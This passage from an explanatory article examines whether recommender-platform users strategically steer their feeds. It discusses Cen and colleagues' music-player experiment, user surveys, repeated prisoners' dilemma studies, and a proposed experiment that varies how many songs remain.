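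Cen and colleagues show that when users are naive, the forecast error shrinks towards zero as the platform's models become more detailed, provided the new algorithm treats similar users similarly. A platform that wants to test new algorithms on old data therefore benefits if its users have no reason to behave strategically.

### Trustworthy algorithms

Cen and colleagues propose that platforms make steering unnecessary instead of trying to outwit users. They call an algorithm κ-trustworthy (κ is the Greek letter kappa) if it meets two conditions:

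1. A user can't get a higher limiting payoff by behaving strategically than by behaving naively.
2. A naive user's limiting payoff is at least κ.

The second condition is needed because a platform can easily meet the first by treating its users badly. If YouTube showed people only videos they disliked, their best strategy would be to ignore everything, which naive users would do anyway. In the film example, the platform could remove the incentive to steer by ignoring the user's clicks and always recommending films at random. She would then like 55% of them, so the algorithm would be trustworthy for κ = 0.55. But she and the platform would both be worse off than when she steered and liked 60% of her recommendations. A platform that recognised exactly which eleven films she likes could meet both conditions with κ close to 1.

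The first condition has a weakness too, because a platform could meet it by making steering harder, for example by burying the "Not interested" button. In Cen and colleagues' model, departing from naive behaviour takes effort, which is subtracted from the strategic payoff. Cen and colleagues recommend reducing what users gain from steering rather than making it harder, but only the payoff guarantee in their definition limits how hard a platform can make it, and that limit is weak if κ is low.

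Platforms may not want to be trustworthy in this sense. Cen and colleagues note that the incentive is weak when a platform benefits greatly from strategic users, makes little use of their data for prediction, or is unlikely to lose them.

#### Giving users a choice of algorithms

Cen and colleagues trace steering to three causes. The platform may have no model that fits the user, she may want different things at different times without the platform knowing, or the algorithm may work against her interests. They first recommend letting her choose between several algorithms, as Twitter did with its personalised, chronological and trending feeds. She can switch when her mood changes and ignore any feed that doesn't suit her. As long as the old feed remains available, she should do at least as well as before.

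The music listener is a clear case of the second cause, because she wants calm music at work but may want the singer in the evening. The next table compares three services over a working session of ten songs.

| Service | Her best response | Her total | What the service records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to one refusal at once | Declines the singer once | 9 | She refuses the singer |
| Reacts after six further songs | Listens to the singer | 8 | She accepts the singer |
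| Offers a separate feed for work | Chooses it and listens | 10 | She plays calm music at work |

She responds straightforwardly to the second and third services, but only her responses to the third reveal what she wants. Cen and colleagues note that some people already create such a choice for themselves by keeping two YouTube accounts.

#### Making it easy to complain

Their second recommendation is to let users tell the platform when it gets something wrong. If giving this feedback takes little effort and the platform acts on it, a user gains little by giving up things she enjoys. The platform also finds out which users its models don't fit. Cen and colleagues warn that constant requests for feedback will annoy people, and they leave the design of such tools to others.

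They argue for both recommendations informally and don't test either. Feedback tools can become another means of steering. A separate work feed could create a similar problem if the service combined records from both feeds. Every time the listener played the singer in the evening, she would then have to consider how it would affect the next day's work music.

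## Do real users respond to the horizon?

The models disagree about how much weight users give to later interactions, but all of them predict that a user with nothing left to gain will respond naively. In 2024, Cen and colleagues tested this with a music player they had built themselves. People did behave differently when they expected personal recommendations afterwards. But the comparison was between some future and none, so it tells us little about the length of the horizon. Laboratory games have varied the length, mostly with two people playing each other. (The percentages derived from published regressions and the experiment proposed at the end are new.)

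### The music-player experiment

Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657 of them. They left out 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behaviour was extremely unusual.

Participants listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. They could like, dislike, skip or restart a song, or jump ahead within it. The player drew at random from popular songs in 16 genres, whatever the participant did. Random selection avoids a problem with real platforms, where someone who behaves differently soon gets different songs, and it becomes hard to tell whether her later behaviour reflects her strategy or the songs.

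Before the first session, the researchers told a random half of the participants that the study was testing a music discovery algorithm, which would learn their tastes and then recommend songs for them to judge. They told the other half that the study was about what music the general population likes, and that a short survey would follow. Cen and colleagues treat the promise of recommendations as a longer horizon. In terms of the cold-start model, the later stage has a positive weight w for the first group and a weight of zero for the second.

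In the first session, everyone was told to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora. Before the second, each participant received one of three messages, again chosen at random. One said that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. The third repeated the earlier instructions and gave no information about the algorithm.

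#### What the promise changed

The table shows how the second session differed for participants who expected recommendations.

| Behaviour in the second session | Effect of the promise |
|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | 3.6 more |
| Skips within the first five seconds of a song | 3.0 more |
| Other clicks on the player, such as pausing or jumping ahead | 6.9 more |
| Average time spent on each song | Roughly a fifth to a quarter shorter |

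All four differences are statistically significant. Cen and colleagues suggest that these participants hurried through the songs to give the algorithm more feedback, instead of staying with the ones they enjoyed. If so, they gave up some enjoyment for better recommendations, which is steering in the strict sense. But the researchers didn't measure enjoyment, so we can't tell how much anyone gave up.

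The promise of recommendations mainly affected people who were already active. Among those who expected recommendations, 17% used the like and dislike buttons more than 20 times, compared with 6% of the others. But the share who used them at most once was almost the same in both groups, at 15% and 14%. This differs from the singer example, where a longer horizon makes a user who has never declined a song start declining.

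Each session lasted five minutes, so participants who skipped more heard more songs and had more chances to press a button. In an appendix, Cen and colleagues report that the promise had no significant effect on the proportion of songs that participants liked or disliked, so the extra likes seem to come from people sampling more songs. Sampling more songs fits the idea that they were training the algorithm, but people might also do this because they had signed up for a study about discovering music.

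#### What the descriptions changed

Participants who read that the algorithm tracked likes and dislikes used those buttons 2.9 more times than participants who received no information. Those who read about listening time used them 3.0 fewer times. The likes-and-dislikes group averaged 11.7 uses and the listening-time group averaged 6.4, although the player worked the same way for both.

The drop is the more interesting result because the message about listening time didn't mention likes, so participants apparently worked out for themselves that the buttons now mattered less. There is also weak evidence that they varied their listening times more from song to song, as they might if they lingered on favourites and cut other songs short. Neither description significantly changed average listening time or the number of fast skips.

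#### Frequent listeners responded more

The promise had a larger effect on the 452 participants who often used music platforms such as Spotify than on the 200 who rarely did.

| Effect of the promise | Frequent users | Infrequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | 4.7 more | 1.5 more |
| Fast skips | 4.2 more | 0.9 more |
| Other clicks | 9.8 more | 0.1 more |

Only the gap in likes and dislikes is significant at the 5% level. Cen and colleagues suggest that frequent users care more about music and so had more to gain from good recommendations. They also point out that these users may have been more comfortable with the player. Neither explanation involves a longer horizon, since both groups could expect the same recommendations at the end of the same study, though they may have valued them differently.

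### Was the horizon the cause?

If participants were strategic under the formal definition, the descriptions should have affected only those who expected recommendations. Someone who will receive none has nothing to influence, so she should like the same songs whatever the algorithm tracks. The next table uses the published regressions to compare participants who received each description with those who received no information.

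| Description of the algorithm | Likes and dislikes, no recommendations promised | Likes and dislikes, recommendations promised |
|---|---|---|
| Watches likes and dislikes | About 41% more | About 34% more |
| Watches listening time | About 30% fewer | About 30% fewer |

The descriptions changed behaviour by about the same amount whether or not there was anything to gain. Cen and colleagues call this surprising and find no strong evidence on any measure that the promise and the descriptions interacted. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference between the columns, but they are hard to reconcile with a model in which people adapt to an algorithm only to improve their own later recommendations.

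Cen and colleagues suggest that habit could explain this, since people who plan ahead on real platforms may keep doing so in a study where it achieves nothing. That would make the effect of the promise look smaller than it is. It would also mean that these people followed the same routine with or without a future to plan for, rather than working out how much future they had. Participants may instead have wanted to help the researchers learn what people like, and so given whichever signal they were told the algorithm used.

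The distinction may not matter much to a platform. If people press "like" more often because they think the platform counts likes, its data depend on what they believe about the algorithm, whatever their motive. But the distinction matters a great deal for predicting how the horizon affects behavior. For example, delaying the platform's reaction won't discourage someone who is acting out of habit.

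#### Two different studies, as far as participants knew

The promise also came with a different explanation of the study's purpose. Half the participants thought they were helping to test a personal music recommender, and half thought they were contributing to a survey of popular taste. Someone in the first half might have gone through many songs because they thought the test required it, rather than because of the promise. Isolating the effect of the horizon would have required giving everyone the same purpose and varying only what came afterwards.

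Cen and colleagues address the related worry that participants were trying to please them by pointing out that each person saw only one description of the study and so could hardly guess the comparison. The promise also increased clicks that none of the instructions mentioned. Participants under 35 made 5.6 more fast skips, while older participants made only 1.3 more, which would be odd if everyone were following the same cue.

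These are good reasons to doubt that participants guessed the hypothesis and acted it out, but they do less to rule out the difference in purpose as an explanation. A participant could conclude that a music-discovery test calls for plenty of feedback without knowing about the other half of the study, and younger and older people might well give that feedback in different ways.

#### What the design could not vary

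The experiment varied whether participants had one later stage or none, but not how long that stage was. The results therefore can't show whether ten later songs would motivate people more than two, or whether people respond only once the horizon passes some threshold.

The number of songs in a session wasn't fixed either. The session ended after five minutes, so a participant could fit in more songs by skipping. In the singer example, the user takes n as given, whereas here n depended partly on the participant's behavior.

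The experiment couldn't show restraint fading towards the end, as it does in the cat video example, because recommendations came only after all the listening was over. Feedback on the last song was therefore as useful as feedback on the first. The regressions suggest that much of the difference between the two groups was already there in the first session. When they control for first-session behaviour, the promise has no significant effect on fast skips, other clicks or average listening time in the second session, although about two-thirds of its effect on likes and dislikes remains. Cen and colleagues rightly leave this control out of their main estimates, because the promise could already have affected the first session. But the adjusted results still help describe the timing. They suggest that people adopted a way of listening when they read what the study was for and then largely kept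 to it.

### What people say they do

After listening, 53% of participants said they had probably or definitely changed how they interacted with songs between sessions. This figure overstates how many adapted to the algorithm. The regression for this question implies that about 40% of those who received no new information also reported a change, perhaps because they had got used to the player.

The question also missed some people who changed their behavior. Participants who said they hadn't changed gave 4.3 more likes and dislikes in response to the promise, compared with 2.9 more among those who said they had. This difference could be due to chance. Cen and colleagues conclude that people may behave strategically without consciously acknowledging it. If so, surveys can miss people who behave strategically as well as count people who don't.

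Several surveys have nevertheless asked people what they do on real platforms:

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues | Participants in the music-player experiment | 47% described clearly strategic behaviour |
| Haupt and colleagues | 100 American TikTok users | Nearly 60% take steps to curate their feed |
| *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* | 100 American users of various platforms | 68% have interacted with an item, and 62% have avoided one, to change their own recommendations |

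The 47% is a rough figure, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Cen and colleagues asked an open question about whether people ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it, and had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions. The May 2025 figures from *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* count anyone who has done these things on purpose even once.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a set of studies comparing people with language-model simulations of them, includes a larger survey. In it, 53% of 234 TikTok users and 54% of 392 Netflix users said they give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down because they want to see more or less of something similar. 51% of the TikTok users and 31% of the Netflix users said they scroll past unwanted content faster than they otherwise would or change how they interact with other content.

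A TikTok user can see hundreds of short videos in an evening, while a Netflix user watches perhaps one film, so the TikTok user sees the benefit of a better feed much sooner. That could explain the gap. But scrolling past videos is also a normal part of using TikTok, and the survey had no question about how long people expected to keep using either service.

#### How much do they give up?

Most of this behaviour takes little effort. Pressing "like" doesn't spoil a song, and scrolling quickly past a boring video may be a relief. One participant in the music-player study hated a song by Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up anyway to hear similar bands. Other users watch things in a private browser window or keep several accounts. Steering in these ways can be worthwhile even over a short horizon, so we can't infer from its popularity whether people plan far ahead.

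In December 2022 and January 2023, Haupt and colleagues asked people what they would do differently if TikTok had a private mode that didn't record what they watched. This comes closer to measuring sacrifice, because anyone who would then watch more of something is presumably holding back from it now.

Of the 100 respondents, 9 said they would watch things they currently avoid because watching them would clog the feed, like the user in the cat video example. Another 9 would explore more. Ten would watch content they didn't want to be associated with, such as embarrassing videos, but this may have more to do with privacy than with later recommendations. The largest group, 45 people, would change nothing and gave no particular reason. Another 14 would change nothing because they didn't want their feed to become less personal.

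Most respondents said that they curate their feed, but only about one in ten described giving up videos they wanted to watch in order to protect it. The sample is small, and the researchers had to sort free-form answers into categories. Still, the smaller figure is more relevant here than the share who curate, because the calculations in the earlier sections are about people who give something up.

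The TikTok respondents also had reason to think about their future on the app. More than 70% had used it for over a year, and about half used it daily. If they had expected to delete it within a week, even fewer might have held back.

### The case for expecting little strategic behaviour

Before these experimental results appeared, three Google researchers, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), wrote in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* that strategic behaviour by users, "if existent at all, is likely to be relatively limited". They expect people mostly to choose whatever they like best from what they are offered, and they think content creators have much stronger reasons to be strategic.

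Part of the disagreement is about what "strategic" means. Boutilier and colleagues reserve the word for actions that anticipate how another agent will act or react. In their example, a listener picks a song she doesn't much like because she expects the service to follow it with better songs by the same artist. Cen and colleagues would call her strategic, but Boutilier and colleagues would say she is only planning, as long as she believes the service follows a stable policy or is trying to help her. She becomes strategic in their sense if she thinks the service is pushing content for its own reasons and tries to stop it.

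By that definition, the user who declines the singer three times to get calm music isn't strategic, because the service follows a fixed rule, but the user in the trust game is, because she has to guess whether the service will betray her. Evidence that people train their feeds therefore contradicts Boutilier and colleagues less directly than it first appears to.

Researchers still disagree about how often people choose something other than what they like best at the moment. Boutilier and colleagues offer no data on this because their paper is about research challenges. They mainly argue that people have limited attention and will rarely think through how the whole system works. This is plausible for the more elaborate models. A jazz fan who avoids hits because other jazz fans avoid them needs to know a great deal about strangers' habits, and none of the surveys suggests that people reason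 this way.

For simpler behaviour, the surveys suggest the opposite. Around half or more of the people in each one say they use likes or similar signals on purpose. However, all of them came from websites that pay people to take part in online studies, and Cen and colleagues warn that their respondents don't necessarily represent the general population. People who do online tasks for money may think about algorithms more than most. It is safest to conclude that steering that takes little effort is common, and that Boutilier and colleagues may well be right about steering that takes more.

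They also predict that steering will become less attractive as platforms explain their recommendations and let people say what they want to see. Instagram's topic controls are a step in this direction, but nobody has yet shown that people who use them stop training their feeds in other ways.

### Games with known and random endings

Economists have varied the horizon directly in experiments with the repeated prisoners' dilemma. They imitate a game without a last round by letting chance decide after each round whether the game continues. If the probability of continuing is three in four, the game lasts four rounds on average, and researchers can compare it with a game that everyone knows will last exactly four.

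In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó ran games with a known ending and games with a random one. Each session had many players, so that people could gain experience without being influenced again by the same partners. The prospect of further rounds made players significantly less likely to exploit each other, and the effect was close to the size theory predicts. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* reports that Dal Bó also found more cooperation with a random ending than with a known one when the expected length was the same.

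Unlike the music-player experiment, this comparison separates the effect of the expected number of rounds from the effect of knowing which round is last. Two groups can expect the same number of rounds and still behave differently because only one knows which round is last.

#### What players learn

*The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* had each participant play between 23 and 77 games with random endings, because one game may not be enough to show how people behave once they understand it. When another round was too unlikely for cooperation to be an equilibrium, players cooperated less as they gained experience, until they rarely cooperated at all. When another round was likely enough, cooperation still didn't reliably become common, even among experienced players.

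People thus seem to learn more readily that a short future isn't worth investing in than how to make use of a long one. This would suggest that even users with hundreds of interactions ahead won't necessarily steer their recommendations, although steering is simpler because it doesn't require a second person to cooperate.

Backward induction predicts that people will never cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) combined earlier experiments with a new one and found that people did cooperate, and that the details of the game significantly affected how much they cooperated at the start. Embrey and colleagues therefore study how cooperation forms separately from how it breaks down. They also note that, after more than fifty years of experiments, the evidence was still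 inconclusive on whether experience makes people cooperate less, as backward induction suggests it should.

Players understand that knowing when a game will end changes how people play it. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked participants what they thought the other player would do. Their answers were mostly accurate, and they expected behaviour to develop differently in games with a known number of rounds than in games that could end at any time.

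#### Playing against a machine

In these games, two people each have to guess what the other is planning. A user facing a fixed algorithm is more like the participants in *Facing the Grim Truth*, who played repeated prisoners' dilemmas against robots.

Suppose a robot cooperates until the player first defects, then defects for the rest of the game. If the chance of another round never changes, a player who should cooperate in the first round should still cooperate in the tenth. Similarly, the user who doesn't know which cat video will be her last should never click.

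Only 1% to 3% of participants followed the rational prediction in every game, and only 3% to 8% did so at least 95% of the time. Most made choices that were certain to lose them money. A substantial minority gambled that the game was about to stop. A user on a recommendation platform would be doing something similar if they gave in and watched a cat video because the session had gone on for a while and they thought it must be nearly over.

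Differences in cognitive ability predicted who made mistakes, while other personal differences predicted a lasting bias towards cooperation. A platform that used an average threshold to predict when users would stop steering could therefore be wrong about most of them, even if the average were right.

#### How much carries over?

The clearest laboratory result is that people cooperate less when they know when the interaction will end. This result applies least to recommendation platforms, because a fixed algorithm doesn't react to the approaching end. In the singer example, the threshold is nearly the same whether or not the user knows when the session will end.

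Whether the ending is known or random should matter more when a user is protecting a feed she already likes, because she can stop protecting it near a known end. She would stop because a worse feed would affect her only briefly, not because she no longer trusts the platform. We therefore can't use the gap between known and random endings in the prisoners' dilemma to estimate the size of this effect.

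Laboratory players also have advantages that users lack. The researchers tell them the payoffs and the chance of another round, and they can start over and play dozens of games. Someone who has used Spotify for six years has played one long game. Nobody has told her the rules, and she never sees what Spotify would have recommended if she had behaved differently. If people make so many mistakes against a robot, they probably make more on a platform.

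A more general finding does carry over, namely that people take the future into account, at least on average, when they know that there may be one and what it is worth. The music-player results are consistent with this, but they don't show that users would distinguish between a future of five songs and one of fifteen.

### An experiment that would vary n

To find out, researchers could give everyone the same study description and the same algorithm, and change only the number of songs left. A player would start with songs that the participant likes fairly well and switch to her favourite kind after k refusals. She would know this rule, and a counter would show how many songs remained. For someone who values the first kind at 0.8 and her favourites at 1, the predictions are as follows:

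| Songs left at the start (n) | One refusal needed | Three refusals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listen | Listen |
| 4 | Listen | Listen |
| 10 | Decline | Listen |
| 20 | Decline | Decline |

The row for ten songs is the most informative because a user who weighs the refusals against the songs that remain should decline in only one column, while a user who steers out of habit, or because she thinks the researchers want her to, might well decline in both.

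Declining a song must not make the next one start sooner. If a clip lasts 30 seconds, declining it should lead to 30 seconds of silence. Otherwise, participants could save time by declining, and bored participants would look strategic.

The values of 0.8 and 1 won't fit everybody. Before the session, participants could choose between hearing clips and receiving small sums of money, which would show roughly how much they value each kind of music. The break-even formula for a known ending would then give each person's threshold.

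A second set of participants would use a player that openly ignores refusals, so the number of songs left should not affect how often they decline. If those with 20 songs left still declined more often than those with four, the cause would be something other than steering, such as impatience at the thought of a long session.

Suppose 20% of participants decline the first song when few songs remain and 35% do so when many remain. The experiment would need about 140 participants per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Showing that the effect appears with one refusal but not with three would take about 250 per group. Simulated participants would be cheaper but may be misleading. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, 94% of the simulated Netflix users claimed to react strategically to unwanted content, compared with 31% of the people they were meant to imitate.

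A variation could test whether restraint fades as the end approaches. Participants would see a series of tempting clips and choose whether to take or skip each one. Taking a clip would earn 1 point but lower every later payoff by 0.1. One group would know that there were exactly 20 clips, and the other would know that the series had a one-in-twenty chance of ending after each clip. The first group should skip the first nine clips, be indifferent about the tenth and take the last ten. The second group should skip every clip, though the results with robots suggest that some participants would take clips anyway, betting that the series was about to end.

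A platform could run a similar test on its real users without changing how long any of them stayed. It could tell some users, chosen at random, that it would clear their viewing history and reset their recommendations tomorrow, and tell others that it would do so in a month. Both groups would have the same purpose and the same algorithm, but what they watched today would affect far fewer recommendations in the first group. If users respond to the horizon, that group should watch more of the videos that people now avoid for fear of filling their feeds with similar ones.
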